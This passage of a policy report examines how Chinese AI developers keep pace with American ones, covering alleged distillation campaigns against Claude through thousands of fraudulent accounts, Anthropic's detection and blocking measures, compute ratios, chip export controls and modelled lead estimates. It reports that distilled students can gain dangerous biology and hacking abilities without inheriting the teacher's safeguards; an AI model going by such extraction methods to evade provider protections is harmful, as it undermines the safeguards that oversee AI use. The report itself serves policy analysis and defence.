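The table has no scores from before the distillation, so it doesn't show how much the students improved. The Hindustan Times article describes a study published in July 2026 that gives scores from before and after. A small DeepSeek model went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. Such a large improvement on one mathematics test may not be typical of other skills.

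Epoch AI also estimated that the models distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models with the same score on GPQA, and at least a hundred times less on MATH. Epoch AI is right to find such a wide difference suspicious, because the savings on the two tests should have been closer if distillation had made the models better in general. The MATH figure probably shows how little compute a developer needs to give a model one narrow skill.

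Two broader comparisons show smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation. Those savings could be larger, though, because some of the models that Olmo 3 beat may also have learned from other models' outputs.

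The other comparison is between OpenAI's large models and the "mini" versions it distils from them. Judging by their speed, the mini versions may have several times fewer parameters. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. But mini models do clearly worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require recalling facts, and people may not notice this difference when they compare short answers.

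One comparison counts training tokens and the other counts parameters, and neither converts precisely into compute. Epoch AI thinks distillation may let a follower approach broad frontier abilities with several times less compute, but probably not with ten times less, which is roughly how much less many followers have.

### What American companies report

The experiments used either models whose developers allowed distillation or a company's own models. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic said that others were distilling their models without permission.

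On 12 February OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives committee on competition with China. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. According to Just Security, a website on law and security policy, OpenAI also wrote in the memo that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected outputs. Google reported that a single campaign had used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract its model's reasoning, but did not name the developer responsible.

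Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) was the most detailed account that month. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its response) with Claude, Anthropic's model, to three Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

According to Anthropic, MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools, and Moonshot also collected data on operating a computer and interpreting images. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning and write out reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

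Whether such quantities matter depends on the company. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as are needed to distil R1. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are far fewer than the 800,000 examples used to train the small model in the July study. The exchanges probably did little for DeepSeek's progress, unless they were unusually valuable or Anthropic missed most of the campaign.

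The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed to it | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | at least 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | at least 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
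| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges. The Hindustan Times article gives the total as more than 180 million messages in five months. The daily averages, calculated by simple division, show how much DeepSeek's activity had grown. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have matched its February total in just over four hours.

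Not all of this traffic became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude as an engineering assistant for its own research.

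If Anthropic is right about the redirected requests, they also make the catch-up lag harder to measure. Someone who tested a Moonshot or DeepSeek model through its developer's own service could have been testing Claude part of the time. Testers who download the weights and run the model themselves avoid this risk.

Zhipu's campaign is relevant to the hacking results in the previous section because its GLM-5.3 was the open model that turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks. Anthropic says that before the model's release, Zhipu's researchers built practice problems from public lists of software flaws, collected solutions from another American company's best model, and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade those solutions. The timing suggests that distillation helped, but nobody has compared GLM-5.3 with a version trained without this data.

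All these attributions come from Anthropic, which has a stake in the matter. It sells the model that the others are accused of copying, supports restrictions on chip exports to China and wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. It says it identified the developers with high confidence, from technical records of the requests and, in some cases, from what other companies had seen. Outsiders can't check those records. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the developers' gains from copying "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not say precisely how large they were.

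### Reuters' documents and the Chinese replies

Reuters gathered evidence that doesn't depend on the American companies by reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to The Straits Times, these show that distillation has spread from university experiments to ordinary industrial use.

Some of the developers openly described using other companies' models to train their own. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring the material before using it to train smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, then trained a smaller model on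 the plans. None of the three organisations answered Reuters' questions.

The documents show that distillation is common, but not that it happens on the scale Anthropic alleges. Distillation is legal, and a university that collects 5,000 answers is doing something quite different from a company that collects millions through false accounts. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, so even small projects may break their terms.

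China's Commerce Ministry says American officials' claims of industrial-scale distillation have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). At a July meeting with American officials in Chengdu, Chinese regulators called distillation a standard development technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. On 1 August the Communist Party magazine *Qiushi* described distillation as legitimate and as a way to keep AI development open to all countries.

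The accused companies have said much less. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published the February accusations, and Zhipu did not immediately answer Reuters in October. Their silence doesn't confirm the accusations, but they haven't rebutted Anthropic's account of particular campaigns in detail.

### How much of the progress distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner also thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the primary factor, but she testified in April, when the largest published count was 16 million exchanges.

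CNAS argues that the companies compete in a harsh market, so using distillation on this scale would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't worthwhile. This is a good reason to believe distillation helps, but companies also spend heavily on things that help only a little. The Hindustan Times article adds that Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. That is weak evidence of distillation, since conversations with both are all over the internet and could have entered the training data by accident.

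Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than on abstract puzzles. CNAS notes that this would be expected if coding and scientific skills were easier to distil. It would be equally expected if developers with limited compute had concentrated on the skills that customers pay for, so this pattern doesn't establish the role of distillation either.

Anthropic says that in its own distillation research, a student model gained dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the collected exchanges contained little about either, because general reasoning carries over from one subject to another. It says the teacher's safeguards did not carry over. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and less well elsewhere. Both could be right, since a student can improve in many subjects but most in the ones its developer chose. Anthropic's September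 report gives no scores for these experiments, so it is hard to tell how large the wider gains were.

### What a distiller still has to do

Toner stresses that distillation cannot copy a whole model, because it supplies only training data. The student models trained on R1's outputs started from Qwen models that Alibaba had already pre-trained. A student's size also limits how much it can learn, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

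Distillation doesn't fully replace reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI whom Epoch AI cites, argues that to reason well in many settings, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error on a large scale. A company copying another's model therefore still needs practice problems, software to run them and enough compute for many attempts. A distilled model starts this stage with better reasoning patterns and can solve more of the problems, so it learns more from its attempts. This makes distillation most useful to companies that are already competent at developing models.

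A follower also needs someone to copy. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 not to distil other companies' models. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese technology outlet LatePost, translated by the newsletter AI Under Heaven, he said distillation would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap with the leaders, and that the company would find it difficult "to truly surpass" them that way. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said something similar two years earlier, warning that China would always be a follower if it only imitated.

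Zhang reportedly admitted that giving up distillation was causing ByteDance to fall behind. This is a poor natural experiment because ByteDance had already banned the distillation of closed models in 2023, so the new rule mainly extended the ban to open ones. The Information reported that Zhang wanted to avoid angering the White House. ByteDance can also tolerate a weaker model for a while because it has other income, whereas a start-up might have to keep distilling to survive.

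Under a freeze, distillers could keep learning from the leaders' existing models, but each further round of copying would probably yield less. To surpass the leaders, they would need the reinforcement learning, experiments and compute that distillation had partly replaced.

### The countermeasures of autumn 2026

In 2026, American developers made their models' outputs harder to collect. Anthropic's first measures included using software to look for suspicious patterns in requests, checking some kinds of account more strictly, and sharing information with other companies. By September, Anthropic was giving customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the responses less useful for training other models.

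On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence suggesting that new methods had reduced the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that the reasoning text they extracted fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning data between accounts, uses an automatic filter to block extraction attempts, and limits or bans persistent offenders. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks.

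The measures also have drawbacks for Anthropic and its ordinary customers. The company says its filter blocks fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand, but some developers have had to change their software to keep using Claude. The Hindustan Times article puts the possible loss at about 5 to 7% of Anthropic's revenue. A company under more financial pressure might find that loss hard to accept, and distillers could move to whichever leading model had the weakest protection. Anthropic says Zhipu did this when it gave up on Claude Fable and turned to Opus 4.6 and another company's model.

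The 90 to 99% figure is encouraging but hard to interpret. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, it comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and the company admits that it doesn't know how long the safeguards will withstand new techniques. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the measured amount could fall without any real decline if distillers had found a method it didn't notice.

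Even a real reduction of that size might leave enough data to be useful. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 99%, about 1.5 million would remain over the same three months, nearly twice the number of examples in the July study. That study trained only a small model, and a frontier developer would need far more. Distillers can also keep using the data they already have, whereas the Spanish yard at Ferrol could not finish *Jaime I* on schedule once British parts stopped arriving. But data from older models become less valuable as the leaders advance.

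A leading developer can protect a model more thoroughly by not selling it to the public. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which was generally available. But a developer that needs sales to pay for its next training run can't withhold every model for long.

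## Company and compute accounts: what a new AI developer needs

A newcomer that copies the leaders still has to pay for researchers, data and computing. The successful entrants of recent years took 1.5 to 3.5 years to produce a competitive model, far longer than the four months by which open-weight models trailed the leaders in early 2026. The slowest took about as long as Germany took to produce the battleship *Nassau*.

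### What DeepSeek's $6 million paid for

In January 2025 DeepSeek became famous for matching the best American models with a training budget of about $6 million. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, according to a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. If $6 million was enough, hundreds of companies could afford to compete.

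The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it then developed into R1. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips and assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.58 million.

DeepSeek ran 2,048 chips at once, so the work took about 57 days. It stated that the $5.58 million excluded its earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded wages, the further training that produced R1, and the chips used to serve customers. It is roughly what a developer that already had the method, data and staff would spend to repeat one successful run.

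The assumed rent also makes the chips look cheap. At an illustrative $30,000 each, buying 2,048 of them would have cost $61 million, not including a building, networking or electricity.

Experiments usually cost more than the final run. Epoch AI reports that they account for most of what AI developers spend on compute, partly because researchers have to test methods at several model sizes, since one that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If a developer put a fifth of its research compute into the final run, it would spend $24 million on experiments for a $6 million run. Wages for a staff of 150 would add a similar amount, $22.5 million a year, at $150,000 each, the middle of Epoch AI's range for junior researchers at DeepSeek.

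The cost of data is harder to estimate. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers distil because they lack the material that large platforms own, such as the YouTube videos available to Google. It predicted that big Chinese technology companies would depend on distillation much less. Anthropic has since attributed its largest distillation campaign to Alibaba, so companies that own platforms evidently still have reason to distil.

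A competitor also needs income or patient investors to pay for the chips that serve its users and for continued research after each release. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Alibaba can draw on its other businesses and plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Start-ups have to raise the money from investors. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Zhipu and MiniMax together raised over $1 billion in Hong Kong in January 2026.

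### How long newcomers took

In the table below, a model counts as competitive if it matched a score the frontier first reached no more than six months earlier. The table uses ECI scores where available and the closest broad comparison otherwise. Time is measured from the company's founding or, for Xiaomi and Meta, from the team's formation. These dates could be off by a few months because founders usually make plans before they register a company.

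| Developer | Start | First competitive model | Time | What it started with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | R1, January 2025 | 18 months | a hedge fund's money, engineers and about 10,000 Nvidia chips |
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 months | Elon Musk's backing; researchers from OpenAI and Google |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 34 months | experienced founders, large investors, rented chips |
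| Xiaomi | April 2023 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September 2026 (borderline) | 41 months | income from phones and cars |
| Meta, relaunch | June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 (probable) | about 9 months | its own data centres, the Llama models and very large hiring budgets |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | none yet, judging by Inkling 2 Mini | more than 21 months | former OpenAI staff and $2 billion |
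| Inflection AI | March 2022 | none | gave up after 24 months | about $1.5 billion |
| 01.AI | March 2023 | none clearly | gave up after about 22 months | a well-known founder and large investors |
| Aleph Alpha | 2019 | none | changed course after about 5 years | German corporate backing |

Several of these times depend on close decisions about whether a model qualifies. DeepSeek's R1 does if DeepSeek lagged o1-preview by 4.3 months, but not if it lagged by 8.5 months, as in the stricter SemiAnalysis comparison. Grok 3 led a popular ranking based on users' votes when it came out. Anyone who distrusts such votes could use Grok 4 instead, with its ECI of 147.4, which would add five months.

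Kimi K2.5 passes narrowly, because GPT-5 had exceeded its score just under six months earlier. In January 2025, Moonshot claimed that an earlier model, Kimi k1.5, had achieved results close to o1's. If that claim holds across a broad range of tests, Moonshot's entry time falls from 34 months to 22.

Xiaomi says MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 44 for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the ECI in July, so a model of similar strength two months later would be about seven months behind and would fail. It would pass on the Artificial Analysis index, where Kimi K3's lag was much shorter. Xiaomi released its first MiMo model only in April 2025, so 41 months probably overstates how long it tried seriously.

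Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, shows that staff and money don't guarantee that a new developer will catch up quickly. Tom's Hardware gives the company's Inkling 2 Mini, released in November 2026, a score of 20, the same as a small Alibaba model and far below the leader's 65. A larger model in the same family might do better.

Meta had already reached the frontier with Llama 3.1-405B. After its successor, Llama 4, disappointed in 2025, the company largely dismantled its old research laboratory and hired a new team at great expense. By late November 2026, Tom's Hardware ranked Meta above every Chinese developer. Meta's nine months were a re-entry, like Germany's return to battleship building in the 1930s with Krupp still in business, so they don't show how quickly a new company could enter.

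The companies that gave up weren't obviously poorer or less able. Inflection's last large model, in March 2024, came close to GPT-4, then a year old, and Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff that same month. 01.AI, a Beijing start-up, did well in a public ranking in October 2024 but stopped training the largest models a few months later. Aleph Alpha's chief executive concluded that having a European language model was not enough of a business. Abu Dhabi's Falcon-180B is another example. These are only the better-known failures, and nobody has counted how many companies tried, so a newcomer's odds can't be estimated from the table.

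Battleships and frontier AI differ much less in entry time than in catch-up lag. Germany's catch-up lag behind *Dreadnought* was more than eight times the recent lag of open-weight AI models. The AI companies that started afresh and succeeded took 18 to 41 months to enter, while Japan took just under three years to get *Kongō* from Vickers and Spain took 69 months for *España*. Followers in AI stay close mainly because they are already established when the leader makes its next advance.

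### What the 16-to-1 compute gap counts

Most of the newcomers in the table are Chinese or American, and the two groups have very different amounts of compute. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) traces the number to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and describes it as an advantage in training compute.

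Heffernan's version fits the other evidence better. He also cites Epoch AI data that give the United States nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China just over 14%, a ratio of about 5 to 1. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* gives China a similar share. The 16 to 1 ratio is therefore unlikely to count every chip in each country, and probably compares the computing power that leading developers on each side can devote to making models.

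Other ratios vary with what the analysts count. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, reports Epoch AI's estimates of where new computing hardware went. Heffernan gives the projected spending of the largest technology companies, and 80,000 Hours gives the ratio for production.

| What is compared | United States to China |
|---|---|
| AI computing power in each country | about 5 to 1 |
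| New AI computing power, 2022 to June 2026 | more than 7 to 1 |
| Infrastructure spending by the largest technology companies, 2026 | about 7.5 to 1 |
| Compute spending in 2025: Anthropic against MiniMax and Zhipu together | more than 10 to 1 |
| Training compute | about 16 to 1 |
| Production of AI computing power | about 50 to 1 |

The gap is widest in production because China imports, smuggles or rents much of the compute it uses. The American figure presumably includes chips that American companies design and Taiwanese factories make. The estimates are also not fully consistent. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of stricter export controls, cites a study in which the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if it tightened those controls. That is a smaller advantage than the 16 to 1 that others report without tighter controls.

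Chinese developers are still competing despite a 16-to-1 disadvantage. Kimi K2.5 used about a ninetieth of Grok 4's estimated training compute and roughly matched its performance. A developer can evidently stay within a few months of the leaders with far less compute than they use. Epoch AI doubts that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete at the frontier itself, and it warns that leaders who can run more copies of their best models will increasingly use them to speed up their own research.

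### Why few companies can supply the chips

Making an AI chip starts with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuits on a silicon wafer. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds machines that use it. The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of these machines to China since 2019. Chinese factories use older machines that have to print the finest layers in several passes, each of which can introduce faults.

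This lowers the share of chips that work. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of about 23% for the most advanced chips from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, compared with over 90% at TSMC in Taiwan. SMIC would therefore need about four times as many wafers to make the same number of working chips. China has begun producing some of its own lithography machines, still of the older type, with about five expected in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

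Memory is a second bottleneck. Training moves numbers between a chip's memory and its processor, and a fast processor sits idle if the numbers arrive too slowly. Advanced AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the computing performance of Nvidia's H100 at a third of the price. The two chips were therefore equal in computing performance per dollar, but not in how fast they could move data for the price.

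The United States has banned sales of this memory to China since December 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory, and the rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT has 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, about a fifth as much as Nvidia's Rubin chip.

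Huawei can't easily make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's total output is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes a lower estimate of 1 to 2%. Both organizations argue for export controls, but the shortage of memory and the low yields make a small share plausible.

Electricity is easier for China to obtain. Anthropic lists cheap and abundant energy among Chinese developers' strengths, and Heffernan finds that China is adding power for data centres faster. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 of them draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A company can sometimes avoid waiting for a slow grid connection. xAI says it installed its first 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days, and it brought in gas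 turbines to help power them.

### Renting instead of buying

A developer without chips can rent them by the hour, wherever the chips are. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but that until November 2026 they could apparently rent the same chips lawfully in a third country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips.

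Both start-ups and large companies used this route. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives, according to 80,000 Hours. They planned to fly home with the finished model.

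Heffernan, citing the Institute for Progress, writes that by the end of 2026 China should have about 1.7 million H100 equivalents of compute from domestic factories, a million each from smuggling and renting, and 850,000 from legal imports. The institute expected rented compute to nearly triple in 2027. Smuggling and renting are hard to measure from outside, and these figures are rough.

Legal chip imports to China depend on both the US and Chinese governments. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chips. Beijing then told Chinese companies to hold off on buying, to protect its own chip industry, and the companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just under the export limits.

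### The November 2026 restrictions

On 19 November 2026 a new American rule extended the controls to rented chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit also covers several data centres linked together and can apply to chips already installed.

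The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 has nearly 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. DeepSeek's V3 cluster would have been 2.7 times the threshold. A Chinese company that stayed just below the threshold could still repeat the V3 run in about five months, but it would have no rented chips left for experiments.

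Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for such companies, so they can't avoid it by paying a foreign firm to do the training. Data centres that already served them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Separately, advanced chips now need a licence to go to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

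The rule could face legal challenges. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill to change the law. The bureau now maintains that its rules have forbidden the practice since 2023.

Two Chinese developers have reportedly felt the effects. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot rents its compute, mostly abroad, and expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027.

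These accounts come from unnamed people, and the rule can't explain all of the delay. Zhipu was already behind within days of the rule taking effect, when existing rentals still had months to run. One source partly blamed better defences against distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects those defences to slow intermediate updates first and the loss of compute to disrupt the large training runs behind new flagships. If so, the rule's main effect won't be visible until well into 2027.

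Suppliers reacted sooner. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* describes data centres offering American buyers capacity they had meant for Chinese buyers. The hourly rent of an Nvidia B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Rents had started falling in October, though, so the rule may not be the only cause. A newcomer outside the restricted countries could find chips slightly easier to rent as a result.

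Chinese developers can also turn to domestic chips. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems using its processors, while Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad. He thinks it will become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but expects Chinese developers to become harder to cut off later. Japan similarly turned to domestic production after buying *Kongō*, but it had British plans and training.

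### Dockyards and data centres

British yards could build hulls faster than the few gun-mounting and armour works could equip them. Similarly, a company can put up a data centre building in months and then wait for chips and memory that a handful of suppliers control. An observer who counts data centres could therefore overestimate a rival's capacity, much as the Admiralty overestimated that of German yards in 1909.

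The resemblance ends once the chips are installed, because a developer can rent a cluster for 57 days and then hand it over to someone else, which a navy couldn't do with a turret works. Owners are keen to find customers. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* quotes one cost model in which a cluster financed mostly by debt has to be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. A newcomer can therefore start without building anything, though the cluster's owner can end the arrangement. Moonshot in late 2026 is closer to the Ottoman navy in July 1914, which was waiting for ships still in British yards, than to Brazil, which already had its dreadnoughts at home.

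Chips also have many uses, so a pause in frontier training would probably not shrink chip factories the way a lack of battleship orders shrank Britain's turret works. Amazon says it can't meet its cloud customers' demand in 2026 or 2027, and chips freed from training would go to other work. The capacity to resume frontier training would remain and probably grow. Inspectors would also have a harder job, because the same building can be used to train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next, while a half-built battleship was of little use for anything else.

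Battleships kept their value longer than AI chips do. The Washington treaty let a member replace a battleship after twenty years, but a chip falls well behind its successors within four or five. The chips DeepSeek started with gave it an early advantage that a competitor starting today could not get by buying the same ones.

The largest difference is that a data centre can run a finished model as soon as someone downloads it.

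### Three levels of entry

New developers still rarely reach the frontier. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. The leaders will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, and a newcomer would need the same scarce chips from the same few suppliers. xAI came close within two years with Musk's money and unrestricted access to American chips. The outlook is much worse for a company without that access. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of any Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, thought China could catch up in that time.

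A well-funded team with experienced researchers and a few thousand good chips, owned or rented, takes about two to three years to get within a few months of the leading developers. Most of the successful newcomers in the table entered this way, but several others with comparable advantages failed. The November rule should slow Chinese start-ups that depend on overseas chips. It affects newcomers in France, India or the Gulf much less, although any that wanted to put their chips in Malaysia or Singapore would now need a licence.

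Using an existing open model takes hardly any time. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which occupy about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits each, as is common. A single server with eight B300 chips has enough memory to hold them, and renting one cost about $1,400 a day in late November 2026.

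## Modelled estimates: what followers would do if the leaders slowed

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, but if American developers paused, Chinese developers would probably take longer than seven months to draw level. They owe part of their present speed to the leaders, and would progress more slowly once the leaders produced less that was new. Nobody has observed the leaders slow down in this way, so every estimate of the effect comes from calculation.

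### How leaders speed up their followers

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, calls this dependence "drafting", after the way a cyclist keeps pace with less effort by riding close behind another. Distillation is the best-known kind, but followers also save money by waiting. Developers pay high prices for the newest training data and practice environments (simulated tasks on which a model learns by trial and error), but suppliers often sell the same material far more cheaply some months later. A developer that waits and pays a tenth of the price gets the same training.

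Leaders also show their followers what is worth building. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a source who thinks DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT in 2022. The company had also considered nuclear fusion and air taxis. If the leaders slowed, followers would keep what they had already learned but would have to choose their next goals themselves.

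Chinese developers progress partly by following the leaders and partly through their own researchers and chips, and it is hard to tell how much of their speed comes from each. The Hindustan Times article compares them to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it, which leaves out the progress they could make on their own.

### The Institute for Progress calculation

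The Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the 16-to-1 compute ratio, has tried to express that advantage in months. According to ChinaTalk's summary, the institute starts with the compute available to the leading developers on each side, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. It then uses the historical relation between compute and capability to convert the 16-fold advantage into a lead of about 13 months. Finally, it estimates that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves Chinese developers about 6.5 months behind.

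A simple formula reproduces these figures. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, so the lead depends on how many times the follower would have to double its compute to match the leader's:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(leader's compute / follower's compute).

A factor of 16 is four doublings, which at 3.25 months each comes to 13 months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes the same estimate by comparing distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. A factor of four is two doublings, or 6.5 months, so the two descriptions agree.

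The calculation assumes that developers in both countries are equally skilled and differ only in compute and distillation. It also assumes that the historical relation correctly separates the effect of compute from that of training methods, which improved during the same years. If some of the progress attributed to compute came from better methods, 13 months is too long. Individual models can also differ widely from the formula's predictions. Kimi K2.5 was trained with one-ninetieth of Grok 4's compute, which would imply a 21-month lead for Grok 4, but it matched Grok 4's score after half a year. The institute's ratio covers all of the developers' compute rather than a single training run, so this example doesn't refute its estimate, but it is a reason to treat the 13 months as approximate.

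The 6.5-month estimate for distillation is even less certain. ChinaTalk calls the evidence behind it useful but scarce, citing DeepSeek's R1 experiments. Epoch AI estimates that distillation may cut the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The formula converts a twofold saving to 3.25 months and an eightfold saving to 9.75, so the institute's figure could easily be wrong by three months in either direction.

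Subtracting one number from the other also assumes that compute and distillation have independent effects. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), also published by the institute, points out that a follower short of chips has to train smaller student models, and so gains less from distillation too.

Other analysts convert compute into time quite differently. The table includes a blog post, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which argues for the position in its title.

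| Source | American compute advantage | American lead | Months of lead per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, without distillation | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 3.25 |
| Fist and colleagues, present lead | 10 to 1 | about 8 months | 2.4 |
| Fist and colleagues, without distillation | 10 to 1 | about 15 months | 4.5 |
| AI Futures Project, forecast | 5 to 1 | 3–6 months | 1.3–2.6 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 10 to 1 | 1–2 years | 3.6–7.2 |

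The estimates differ partly because the sources measure different leads. AI Futures Project forecasts the actual lead, after any copying, and notes that both countries divide their chips among many companies and other uses. But even the institute's two publications differ. One gives a longer lead without distillation for a tenfold advantage than the other gives for a sixteenfold advantage.

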